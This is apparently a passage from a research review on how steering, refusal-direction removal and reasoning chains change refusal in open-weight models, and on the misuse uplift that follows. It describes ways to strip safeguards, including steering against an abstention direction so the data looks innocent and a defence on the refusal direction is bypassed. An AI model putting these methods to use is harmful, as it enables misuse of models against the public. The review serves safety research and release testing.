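A chain's text can therefore give a misleading impression of deliberation. Between 15% and 34% of chains switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Ri and colleagues sampled 100 answers from just before and just after each switch, and found that 71% to 92% of the switches had no significant effect on the answer. About three-quarters came when the model was already giving the same outcome at least 95% of the time. The switches that did have an effect nearly always moved the answer in the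 direction the text suggested.

Predicting an outcome doesn't show that the model has already decided it. Many requests are clearly acceptable or clearly unacceptable, and a model may reason its way to the same verdict on them every time. Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately chose requests on which different chains of reasoning led to different verdicts.

Reblitz-Richardson showed more directly that the reasoning chain can change whether a model refuses. He placed a prewritten analysis at the start of gpt-oss-20b's chain. When the analysis treated the request as harmful, the model refused all seven harmless requests it had previously answered. When the analysis excused the request, the model complied with six of ten requests it had previously refused, or five when he repeated the test. The samples are very small, but these reversals would not have happened if the model's decision had been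 fixed before it began reasoning. Most likely, the model starts with a strong tendency to refuse or comply, which the chain usually confirms but occasionally reverses.

### Steering with the chain kept, removed or rewritten

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effect of the activations from the effect of the text. They used one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and 100 harmful requests that it refused when left alone. They steered against refusal directions and varied what happened to the chain of thought:

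| Steering | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Original | 0% |
| On | Original | 39–43%, depending on the direction |
| On | None | 70% |
| On | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| Off | Taken from the steered model | 48% |

The steered model complied with about two in five requests when its original reasoning chain, which gave reasons for refusing, was kept. Removing the chain raised compliance to 70%, so the chain had been contributing to the refusals. Yang and colleagues do not report how often the unsteered model complies without a chain, so it is unclear how much of the 70% came from steering and how much from removing the chain.

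When the model wrote a new reasoning chain under steering, compliance rose to 94%. The edit now affected both the reasoning and the answer, and the two no longer conflicted. To measure the effect of the new text alone, the researchers gave the steered chain to the unedited model, which answered 48% of the requests and refused the rest. Refusal in this model therefore depends on both the activations and the text, and changing only one of them removes about half of the refusals.

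The 94% figure applies to attackers, because an attacker who runs an edited model lets it write its own reasoning chain with the edit in place. The 39% figure applies only when someone copies in the original chain from an unedited run, which an attacker has no reason to do. It therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes a model resistant to steering by an attacker.

These rates are the best across the layers the researchers tried, so an edit chosen without testing would do worse. They come from one answer per request, and the automatic judge agreed with human labels on 86% of a sample of 50. Errors of that size could shift each figure by several points but would not explain the gap between 39% and 94%.

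### Removing the direction from four models

Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a refusal direction instead of steering against it, and they too let the models write their reasoning chains with the edit in place. On 487 held-out requests, removing the more effective of two directions cut gpt-oss-20b's refusal rate from 93.4% to 3.5%. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 60.0% to 7.5%.

The edit worked less well on the 24 requests that all four models had always refused. With the better direction for each model, the average score was 0.89 for the distilled Llama model, 0.82 for the distilled Qwen model, 0.60 for Qwen3-8B and 0.56 for gpt-oss-20b. The distilled Llama model reached only 0.29 with the other direction. These results are the main evidence that removing refusal is less reliable in reasoning models than in chat models, and they come from a small set of requests.

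The results agree with those of Yang and colleagues. On the one model both groups tested, the best edits gave 94% compliance and an average score of 0.89, although the first figure comes from counting answers and the second from grading them. Yang and colleagues show how much an edit can increase compliance when it affects the whole chain of thought. Yamaguchi and colleagues show how much the result varies with the model and the direction.

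Removal also made the models worse at other tasks. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested them on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and hard reasoning puzzles. Scores typically fell by 5% to 30% in relative terms; a 20% loss would take a model from 50% correct to 40%. General test scores barely moved in the chat models that Arditi and colleagues edited. Removing one of the two directions also left gpt-oss-20b unable to finish 40% of its chains, some of which looped endlessly or turned into gibberish. An attacker can run a failed request again, because the chains that finished led to high scores. The loss of ability is harder to get around and would matter most to someone who wants help with a difficult technical task.

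Reblitz-Richardson got a very different result with gpt-oss-20b. Removing one direction turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and removing a second turned none. Removing a third stopped the model refusing in 88% of cases, but only by making its text incoherent. He used different requests from Yamaguchi and colleagues and excluded incoherent text, which may account for some of the difference. Until someone explains the rest, the 3.5% figure is weak evidence that removing one direction reliably works on this model.

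### Refusals that disappear at the end of the chain

Some reasoning models comply with harmful requests even when nobody has edited them. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) traced part of the cause to the last few tokens of the reasoning chain. They trained a probe on 256 examples to estimate from an activation how likely the model was to refuse, and applied it to every token. In poorly aligned models, the estimate rose during reasoning, levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models, and then dropped sharply at the standard tokens that close the chain. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Well-aligned models, including Phi-4 and Qwen3's thinking version, showed little or no cliff.

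A small number of attention heads, the units that make up attention, lowered the estimate at the cliff. When Yin and colleagues switched off the 3% that lowered it most, attack success rates fell below 10%. The two distilled DeepSeek models had started at 31% to 32% on one benchmark and at 19% and 38% on another.

The researchers also repaired both models by fine-tuning them on the 700 examples with the largest cliffs, out of a safety set of about 40,000. Attack success fell to between 3% and 6%, and general knowledge scores dropped by a point or less. The small number of examples needed suggests that these models could already recognise harmful requests but often failed to refuse them.

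However, the probe may detect harmful topics rather than an intention to refuse, because its refusal examples came from a set of harmful requests and its other examples came from ordinary conversations. If so, the plateau would show only that the model represents the topic of the request. The experiment with attention heads is better evidence because it changed what the models did.

Yin and colleagues also found that cutting the chain short made refusals more common. Yang and colleagues found that removing the chain from one of the same models made refusals less common. The two groups started from different requests. Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model had refused, so every chain they removed had ended in refusal. In a poorly aligned model, many other chains lead towards compliance, and cutting those short makes the model safer.

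### When reasoning makes a model less safe

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested four Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of thought. Turning on the chain of thought raised the share of harmful responses in all four. The rise was largest in the 32-billion-parameter model, from 7.6% to 23.1%. The researchers read the chains and found that they often focused on carrying out the task thoroughly and neglected the question of whether to do it at all. They call the effect reasoning-induced misalignment.

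The size of the effect depends on what counts as a harmful response. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested four models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* and found that an average of 9.3% of responses were unsafe without a reasoning chain and 16.3% with one. The 16.3% includes responses in which only the chain was unsafe. Counting only final answers, the figure was 10.8%. Someone running their own copy of a model can read the chain, so unsafe reasoning matters for misuse even when the model then refuses.

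Ri and colleagues also compared models with thinking on and off, counting refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Between 70% and 97% of requests had the same outcome either way. Thinking did not make any model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. When it changed the outcome, it made Qwen, Olmo and Phi more likely to comply with both kinds of request, and gpt-oss-20b more likely to refuse both.

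Training a model to reason can have a similar effect. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on school mathematics problems, and harmful responses rose by about five percentage points on average. Fine-tuning on the same problems with answers that only copied text from the question made almost no difference, so the reasoning seems to have caused the rise. They also rewrote the worked solutions to include shortcuts, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess instead of re-examining it. Harmful responses then rose in all eight models, by about 15 points on average, compared with about two points for solutions of similar length without the shortcuts. This gives some support to Chang and colleagues' suspicion that models may refuse less when they check their own reasoning less, although Yan and colleagues changed the training text and not the activations.

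They also looked for the neurons (individual units in the feed-forward network) that were most active when a model refused. Switching these off increased harmful responses by an average of 13.3% and reduced mathematical accuracy by 18.2%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons slightly reduced harmful responses and lowered accuracy by 7.3%. If refusal and reasoning share parts of the network, an edit aimed at refusal would also damage reasoning, which could explain the losses that Yamaguchi and colleagues measured.

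### Copied reasoning and training on a safety policy

The models in these studies learned to reason in different ways. DeepSeek made its small distilled models by fine-tuning existing ones on about 800,000 samples of DeepSeek-R1's output. R1 had safety training on 106,000 labelled prompts, but DeepSeek documents no safety training for the distilled models. They learned to write text that looks like R1's reasoning without being rewarded for reaching a safe decision.

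OpenAI trained gpt-oss with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy in its chain of thought. The model first learns from examples to recall the relevant rules and work out whether they allow the request. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the behaviour that a judge model scores highly for safety. When gpt-oss-20b refuses, its chain of thought often names the rule that the request would break.

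This difference in training may explain why the distilled Llama model's decision depended on its first sentence, while gpt-oss-20b's formed gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest this only as a possibility, because the two models also differ in size. Li and colleagues attacked 32 open models, using prompts and text inserted at the start of the response, and found the same ordering. The two gpt-oss models were among the three safest, and the distilled DeepSeek models were among the most vulnerable. Under one prompt attack, distillation raised Llama 3.1 70B's attack success rate on a standard benchmark from 7.9% to 58.6%.

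Reasoning ability alone does not produce this safety. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that two Phi-4 reasoning models did well on reasoning tests but scored much worse on safety than models trained specifically to reason about safety. Part of gpt-oss-20b's advantage also comes from a general tendency to refuse. On the difficult requests that Ri and colleagues chose, it complied with 26.5% of the harmful ones, compared with 47% to 87% for the other models, but it also refused 44.9% of the harmless ones.

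Training models to copy policy-based reasoning from examples gives poorer results. Ri and colleagues fine-tuned models on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples that reason from a safety policy. Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests fell from 86.9% to 41.0%, but its refusals of harmless ones rose from 6.0% to 45.5%. Although meant to improve safety, the same training raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance with harmful requests from 26.5% to 71.7%, undoing much of what OpenAI's training had achieved.

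Deliberation gives real protection against people who can only supply text. When Li and colleagues wrote the opening of gpt-oss-120b's response for it, none of the model's responses on one benchmark were unsafe with its reasoning on, but 35.2% were unsafe with its reasoning reduced. Someone who holds the weights can also change the process that writes the reasoning. When Yang and colleagues did this, the reasoning shifted from supporting refusal to supporting compliance. For someone with the weights, deliberation is mostly one more thing to edit, although it makes the edit less predictable and more damaging to the model's other abilities. gpt-oss-20b may be harder to edit cleanly than the distilled models.

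### Do the results carry over to larger models?

All the steering and direction-removal experiments on refusal described here used reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Most of these models were trained by distillation, which makes them convenient to study but a poor guide to models that had extensive safety training of their own.

Size alone probably does not protect a model. Li and colleagues tested models from 3 to 235 billion parameters and found no consistent relation between size and safety, though within most families the larger models were more vulnerable. They attacked the models with text, however, and resistance to text attacks is weak evidence of resistance to edits. Earlier experiments with edits are better evidence. Arditi and colleagues removed refusal from chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, and Vitenko suppressed doubt in a reasoning model with 235 billion.

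Edits are therefore likely to raise harmful compliance in larger reasoning models too. The percentages are much less likely to hold for them, as is the 5% to 30% loss of ability. That loss could shrink if larger models keep refusal and reasoning more separate, or grow if their refusals depend on longer deliberation. Comparing gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b would test this well, because OpenAI trained both to reason over a safety policy and they differ mainly in size.

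## How edits to other behaviours weaken refusal

An edit that makes a model less likely to answer "I don't know" can also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the person making the edit used only harmless questions. Edits to a model's personality or output format can have the same side effect. This gives someone who wants to strip a model's safeguards another way to do it, and other developers may weaken them by accident.

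None of the experiments on hedging and self-checking described earlier counted refusals of harmful requests. The closest evidence is about abstention, where a model declines to answer because it lacks a reliable answer. Hedging and abstention seem to be related, since the features that Mazzaccara and colleagues suppressed to remove hedges also affected whether the model answered "I don't know". But the claim that suppressing hedges would weaken refusal is still an inference.

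### Steering against abstention

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from three sets of harmless questions that have no good answer. In the first set, the accompanying passage lacks the fact needed to answer the question. The second set consists of mathematics problems with no solution, and the third of questions that assume something false. Each set also includes similar questions that do have answers, so the researchers could compute a difference-in-means direction from the answerable questions towards the unanswerable ones.

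The three directions overlapped only partly, with dot products between 0.24 and 0.57 once each had length one. To isolate what they shared, Lim and colleagues looked for the vector v of length one that makes this sum as large as possible:

(d₁·v)² + (d₂·v)² + (d₃·v)²

The resulting shared direction captured 55% to 67% of the three directions' combined squared length, compared with 33% if they had been at right angles to each other. It was also almost identical to a plain average of the three.

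Adding this direction made three models abstain on 78% to 100% of answerable questions that they had previously answered. The models also abstained on 88% to 93% of general-knowledge questions from a fourth set, which was not used to find the direction. Random vectors of the same strength produced abstention rates of at most 13%. Steering with this direction led to a different kind of declining than steering towards refusal. Asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama 3.1 replied under this steering that there was no record of any such person. When steered towards refusal instead, it replied that it couldn't provide information on that.

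Lim and colleagues then subtracted the abstention direction and gave each model 100 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that each model did not refuse, with the share that drew a harmful response in brackets.

| Steering | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% (3%) | 1% (0%) | 4% (0%) |
| Against a random direction | 7% (2%) | 1% (0%) | 9% (6%) |
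| Against abstention | 88% (84%) | 72% (36%) | 100% (94%) |
| Against abstention, after removing its overlap with refusal | 87% (78%) | 40% (12%) | 42% (32%) |
| Against refusal | 84% (77%) | 98% (83%) | 76% (65%) |

A direction computed only from harmless questions removed most refusals in all three models. Two older models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, gave similar results, with harmful response rates of 93% and 76%.

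The two figures in each cell differ because a model can fail to refuse without giving a harmful answer. This happened most often with Qwen3.5, which tended to reinterpret the request as something innocent and answer that. An automatic classifier labelled the responses as harmful or not, and its labels matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 200. But a response classified as harmful can still be wrong or useless, and Lim and colleagues did not test whether the answers would have helped anyone.

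The experiment has two other limits. Qwen3.5 can reason before it answers, but the researchers switched its reasoning off, so none of these models wrote a chain of thought. They also tested only one random direction per model, which gives little idea of how much the effects of random directions vary. The gap between 7% and 88% is too large for this second limit to undermine the main result, but there is still some doubt about how harmless it is to push a model in a random direction.

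The direction may also represent something broader than abstention. When the researchers added it, the models abstained on 64% to 90% of conversational openers that gave them no reason to abstain. Llama 3.1 responded to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no prior conversation or context. If the direction represents a general tendency to hold back, its effect on refusal is less surprising.

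### What abstention and refusal share

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety, using 213 groups of four closely matched prompts. In each group, one prompt asks for something the model cannot know, such as the phone number of an invented person, one asks for something it should not provide, and the other two are harmless counterparts. In six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a dot product of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike.

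Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to declining and then specifies why. The shared part of the two directions peaks in the first half of the network and makes words such as "sorry" more likely and "sure" less likely. The parts specific to each kind of declining separate sharply only in the last layers, where one relates to missing information and the other to law and privacy. If they are right, an edit that weakens the shared part would weaken both behaviours, which fits what Lim and colleagues found.

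However, Son and colleagues only added directions to make models decline more, so they did not test whether subtracting one weakens refusal. They also found that a classifier trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. In Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, subtracting the abstention direction removed more refusals than subtracting the refusal direction did, although the classifier results might suggest that editing abstention would have little effect on refusal. A direction that distinguishes prompts poorly can still strongly affect later layers.

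Estimates of the overlap vary widely. Lim and colleagues measured 0.25 in Llama 3.1 and 0.68 in Gemma 3. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found only 0.19 in Qwen3-4B. They used pairs of prompts that differ in a single phrase, such as a question about a real novel and the same question about an invented one. The studies used different models, layers and questions. Many of the unanswerable prompts that Son and colleagues wrote concern sensitive subjects, such as personal data, which may have made the two kinds of declining look more alike than they are for ordinary trivia.

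Itai and colleagues also provide the missing test with reasoning switched on. In Qwen3-4B, steering along the direction for missing knowledge changed how often the model refused harmful requests, but steering along a separate direction for ambiguous questions had almost no effect. An edit that stops a model asking for clarification may therefore be safer than one that stops it admitting ignorance. The pattern of effects was nearly the same with reasoning on and off, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.93 on the two measures. This suggests that Lim and colleagues' result would carry over to reasoning models, although the evidence comes from one small model and gives little indication of how large the effect would be.

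Removing refusal can also change other behaviours. Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B who played an invented character in a film. The unedited model did not identify anyone by that name. After they subtracted the refusal direction, the model named an actress who does not exist. Someone who removes refusal to get dangerous information may therefore get a model that makes up more of that information.

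### Edits to personality and format

A link between abstention and refusal is plausible because both are ways of declining. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested traits with no obvious connection to refusal, including openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. They steered six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and gave them 100 harmful requests, either as written or inside one of two simple jailbreaks.

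Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the changes were usually below 15 points, but steering Qwen2.5 14B towards self-awareness raised its rate from 4% to 42%. Adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%.

A trait's meaning did not reliably predict how steering towards it would affect refusal. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models more compliant with harmful requests, as one might expect. But steering towards coordinating with other AI systems or opposing LGBTQ rights made them less compliant. The latter also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

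In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied edits that a company might make to improve its product. They used harmless instructions to compute one direction for complying with requests and another for answering in JSON, a structured format that other software can read. They then tested three older chat models on 400 harmful requests.

The compliance direction raised Llama 3 8B's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5% without any jailbreak. The benefit was very small by comparison, with refusals of harmless requests falling from 2% to zero. This is not very surprising, because the researchers found the direction by contrasting refusals with compliant replies, so it was close to a refusal direction with the sign reversed.

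The JSON direction is the better test, since it concerns only the layout of an answer. It raised Llama 2 7B's rate of valid JSON from 61% to 74%, and the attack success rate from zero to 11.5%. Both edits also made jailbreaks more effective. An automated attack that keeps rewriting its prompt in response to the model's answers succeeded on 77% of requests against the original Llama 2, 95% after the compliance edit and almost 89% after the JSON edit. The success rates of two other attacks rose by 4 to 14 percentage points, but Xiong and colleagues tried those on only 50 requests, so the smallest rise amounts to two extra successes.

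Korznikov and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Xiong and colleagues, found that even random vectors can weaken refusal. The random vectors that Lim and colleagues used hardly weakened it, so the risk probably depends on the model, the vector and how strongly the vector is applied.

### Overlap and opening words

There are two main explanations for these side effects. The first is that the edited direction overlaps with refusal, as in the toy example where editing hedging also lowered checking. Li and colleagues compared each steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction to its effect on the attack success rate. Under the jailbreak with the clearest effects, overlap explained 85% to 91% of the variation in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B.

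Despite that strong correlation, removing the overlap left most of the harm in place. When Li and colleagues deleted the refusal component from each vector before adding it, the average change in attack success rate shrank by 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest two reasons. Refusal may depend on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, and a vector that overlaps with one of them may overlap with others that remain after the deletion. Later layers may also turn what is left of the vector into a change in refusal.

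The same test gave mixed results for abstention. Removing the overlap reduced non-refusal by 32 points in Qwen3.5 and 58 in Gemma 3, but by only one point in Llama 3.1. Part of the difference is geometric. If two directions of length one have a dot product of c, removing the overlap leaves a vector of length √(1 − c²). That is 97% of the original length for Llama 3.1, where c is 0.25, and 73% for Gemma 3, where c is 0.68. Lim and colleagues then rescaled each remainder to full strength, so the test shows whether the effect survives without the overlap, but not what share of the original effect the overlap caused.

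The amount of overlap still doesn't predict how much the repair helps. Gemma 2 had an overlap of 0.30, and Tulu-3, a differently trained version of the Llama 3.1 base model, had a similar overlap of 0.32. Removing the overlap lowered non-refusal by 46 points in Gemma 2, by 12 in Tulu-3, and by 1 in Hermes-3, which comes from the same base model as Tulu-3. Something about the Llama 3.1 base model may link abstention and refusal in a way that the overlap doesn't capture, but Lim and colleagues did not identify it.

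The second explanation concerns the first few words of the answer. Because each token depends on those before it, the probability of an answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest of the answer, given the opening)

Suppose a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time and always continues as it began. If an edit lowers the refusal rate to 60%, harmful answers rise from 2% to 40%, even if the edit has no effect on any later word. Consistent with this, Xiong and colleagues found that the original and steered models' predictions along the same text differed most over the first few tokens, after which the difference levelled off.

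This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. An edit that makes a model write JSON has to change the opening of its response, because JSON begins with a bracket or similar symbol. Xiong and colleagues also didn't test whether restoring the original opening would restore the refusal. They report a related change in Llama 3's activations, where about 60% of harmful prompts moved into the region occupied by harmless ones, but they measured this on a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances.

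Opening words could account for some of the effect that Lim and colleagues still saw after removing the overlap. Refusals and abstentions often begin alike, and the common direction that Son and colleagues found makes words such as "sorry" more likely. Subtracting the abstention direction could therefore make those openings rarer even when the direction has no component along refusal at the edited layer. This is untested, because Lim and colleagues did not measure the probabilities of opening words. It also doesn't explain why the remaining effect was so much larger in Llama 3.1 than in Gemma 3, and it is harder to apply to reasoning models, whose first words begin a chain of thought rather than the answer.

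The two explanations are compatible, because an edit can reduce refusal through overlap and the reduction can then show up in the opening words. The best evidence that the opening words matter comes from a repair that targets them.

### Repairing the steering vector

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, used optimisation to learn which direction to delete from a steering vector, rather than assuming it was the refusal direction. They wanted the steered model to refuse harmful requests at least as readily as the original, keep the intended change in behaviour, and not refuse more harmless requests. During training, they measured refusal using only the probabilities of typical refusal words in the first four tokens.

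They tested the method on vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The table gives attack success rates averaged over the three behaviours and seven conditions, one with plain requests and six that each use a different jailbreak.

| Steering | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
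| Refusal direction removed from the vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed from the vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the standard refusal direction helped only a little, as in the earlier audit. Removing the learned direction brought both Qwen models below their unsteered rates and left Llama 3.1 within a point of its unsteered rate. The repair also worked against three kinds of jailbreak not used in its training. It was trained on four tokens but reduced full-length harmful answers, which supports the explanation based on opening words.

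On average, the vectors had 105%, 88% and 113% of their original intended effect in the three models. False refusals on borderline harmless requests rose by at most about four points. In a test on Llama 3.1 without the limits on side effects, false refusals rose by 50 points, so the model was safe mainly because it refused so many requests.

For these behaviours, most of the loss of safety can be separated from the intended effect. This may be harder for abstention, because a single signal may make a model decline both unanswerable and harmful requests. Li and Kasneci did not try the method on an abstention vector.

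Xiong and colleagues tried a simpler repair for their compliance vector, recomputing it from a mixture of harmless requests with compliant replies and harmful requests with refusals. On Llama 3, this cut the attack success rate from 36% to 5%, compared with 4% for the unedited model in the same test. Under the automated jailbreak, the rate fell from 93% to 76%, close to the unedited model's 73%.

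### Accidents and deliberate edits

These repairs suit a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers and steers it to abstain less or to format its answers better. Its customers can send only text, but the edit may make the model easier for them to jailbreak. Tests of the intended improvement would not reveal this, because they would show only better JSON or fewer needless refusals. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing safety with and without the steering before release, and again whenever the vector or its strength changes. This advice is sound, and the testing costs little compared with training a model.

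The repairs do not protect against someone who wants to remove the safeguards. Each one changes the steering vector, which the person doing the steering chooses, so an attacker can leave the repair out. The model's original developer cannot prevent this by building the repair into the weights.

Steering against abstention adds little for an attacker who can already edit refusal directly. At the same strength, it produced more harmful responses than steering against refusal in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, but fewer than half as many in Qwen3.5. Its main advantage is that finding the abstention direction requires no harmful requests, so the data would not look suspicious to someone screening it. It can also bypass a defence that protects only the known refusal direction. In Llama 3.1, steering against the abstention direction still produced harmful responses to 78% of requests after the researchers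 had removed its overlap with the refusal direction.

The edit also makes the model less reliable for the attacker. Lim and colleagues gave the models unanswerable questions on which they had always abstained. When steered against abstention, the models abstained on only 7% to 22% of these questions, compared with 58% to 82% when steered against a random direction. A model edited this way would comply with more harmful requests, but it would also try to answer more unanswerable questions.

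## What a model without safeguards adds to misuse

An attack success rate measures how often a model answers harmful requests, not whether the answers are right or whether someone who follows them can do anything they couldn't do before. A model might answer every question about growing a virus and get most of them wrong. It might also get them all right and still be little help to a person who has never worked in a laboratory. Most of the refusal experiments described so far measured willingness to answer, which the edits raise easily, but how much misuse follows depends on how accurate the answers are and what harm a person can do with them.

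### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combined willingness and competence in one figure, which they call effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is the difference between this figure for a model without its safeguards and the figure for the version its developer released.

Accuracy is the model's score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless but cover knowledge related to weapons and hacking. The researchers counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal could not lower the score. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers, as judged by another model. A more direct test would have experts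 mark answers to realistic dangerous questions. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be a security risk.

Researchers removed the safeguards from Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion, using fine-tuning or direction removal. Most of the original Llama-3 models answered fewer than 5% of the requests about biological weapons, while the altered ones answered up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy on the biology questions, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. Meta's safety training had made these models less willing to share dangerous knowledge but had not removed that knowledge.

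Suppose compliance rises from 5% to 95% at every size. The smallest model's figure goes from 0.55 × 0.05, or about 0.03, to 0.55 × 0.95, or about 0.52. The largest model's goes from about 0.04 to about 0.81. The gap is about 0.5 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest, and this difference comes entirely from the larger model's greater knowledge. The measured gap also widened with size in both families.

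The figure is rough. A model with no relevant knowledge would score 25% on four-option questions by guessing, so it would still get 0.24 (0.25 × 0.95) if it answered 95% of harmful requests. The figure is also too high if a model is less accurate when it answers a dangerous question at length than when it picks from four options, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. Their result for the 405-billion-parameter model comes from fine-tuning alone, because they could not apply direction removal to a model of that size.

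The widening gap still matters to anyone who tests a model before release. Among the released versions, effective dangerous capability stayed roughly flat as models grew, because most of the larger ones knew more but also refused more reliably. A developer who tested only those versions would see no increase in danger. Dombrowski and colleagues found no published tests by Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek of models with safeguards removed.

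An attacker also needs the altered model to write usable answers. On 100 harmless trivia questions, fine-tuning typically lowered answer quality by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The multiple-choice scores had not shown this loss. Direction removal left quality almost unchanged, in line with the 2024 results of Arditi and colleagues. However, similar edits have reduced the ability of reasoning models by more.

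### Tests with working attacks

Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 are now old models, and multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of what a model can do. Most newer measurements are of hacking, where testers can run the model's code to see whether it works.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. In 50 of 410 attempts, the model wrote working code to exploit known flaws in web browsers (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders five months earlier, succeeded 56 times. In a separate set of tests, GLM-5.3 with its safety restrictions removed complied with every harmful request (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

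Removing GLM-5.3's restrictions was hardly necessary, because simple techniques got past its original safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models, though this comparison deserves some caution because it comes from Anthropic, which sells models that compete with Z.AI's. But *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly reports that safeguards barely hindered its testers when they used two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

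When safeguards are so weak that a person can already get most of the answers with a prompt, removing them adds little. The safety gap would then be small even for a very capable model, so a small gap is reassuring only if the model also has little dangerous ability without safeguards.

GLM-5.3 can carry out some simulated multi-stage cyberattacks, as well as write isolated pieces of code. The AI security firm Irregular tested it on 13 such attacks, and it completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular had not recorded a better result from any openly available model. One AISI test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, at an estimated $46 for a full-length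 run. The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes the demonstration closest to a real attack. The research group gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

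In these tests the model did much of the attacker's work. A real attacker would still have to choose a target and avoid getting caught, and the tests didn't measure how well a beginner would manage. Even so, a hacking model can act directly on other computers, while someone who gets answers about biology from a model still has to do the laboratory work.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested what people could do with that kind of help. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory for up to eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants attempted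 five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants had safety training but no instruction in the methods, and they had to choose the right materials themselves.

The models ran without the usual filters on prompts and answers, so the trial comes close to measuring what a model adds when it doesn't refuse requests. However, the models presumably kept their refusal training.

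Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models seem to have helped most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with them and 55.3% without. That difference was just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). The group with AI models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

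So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore ran an unplanned analysis that pooled results from all the tasks. It estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered people's chances by a quarter or more than doubled them. People with AI models did get further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

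The effect was modest even though leading models outperform experts on some written biology tests, probably in part because novices could not recognise the models' mistakes. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents. Edits that suppress doubt would probably make such mistakes harder to spot. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows manual technique better than text.

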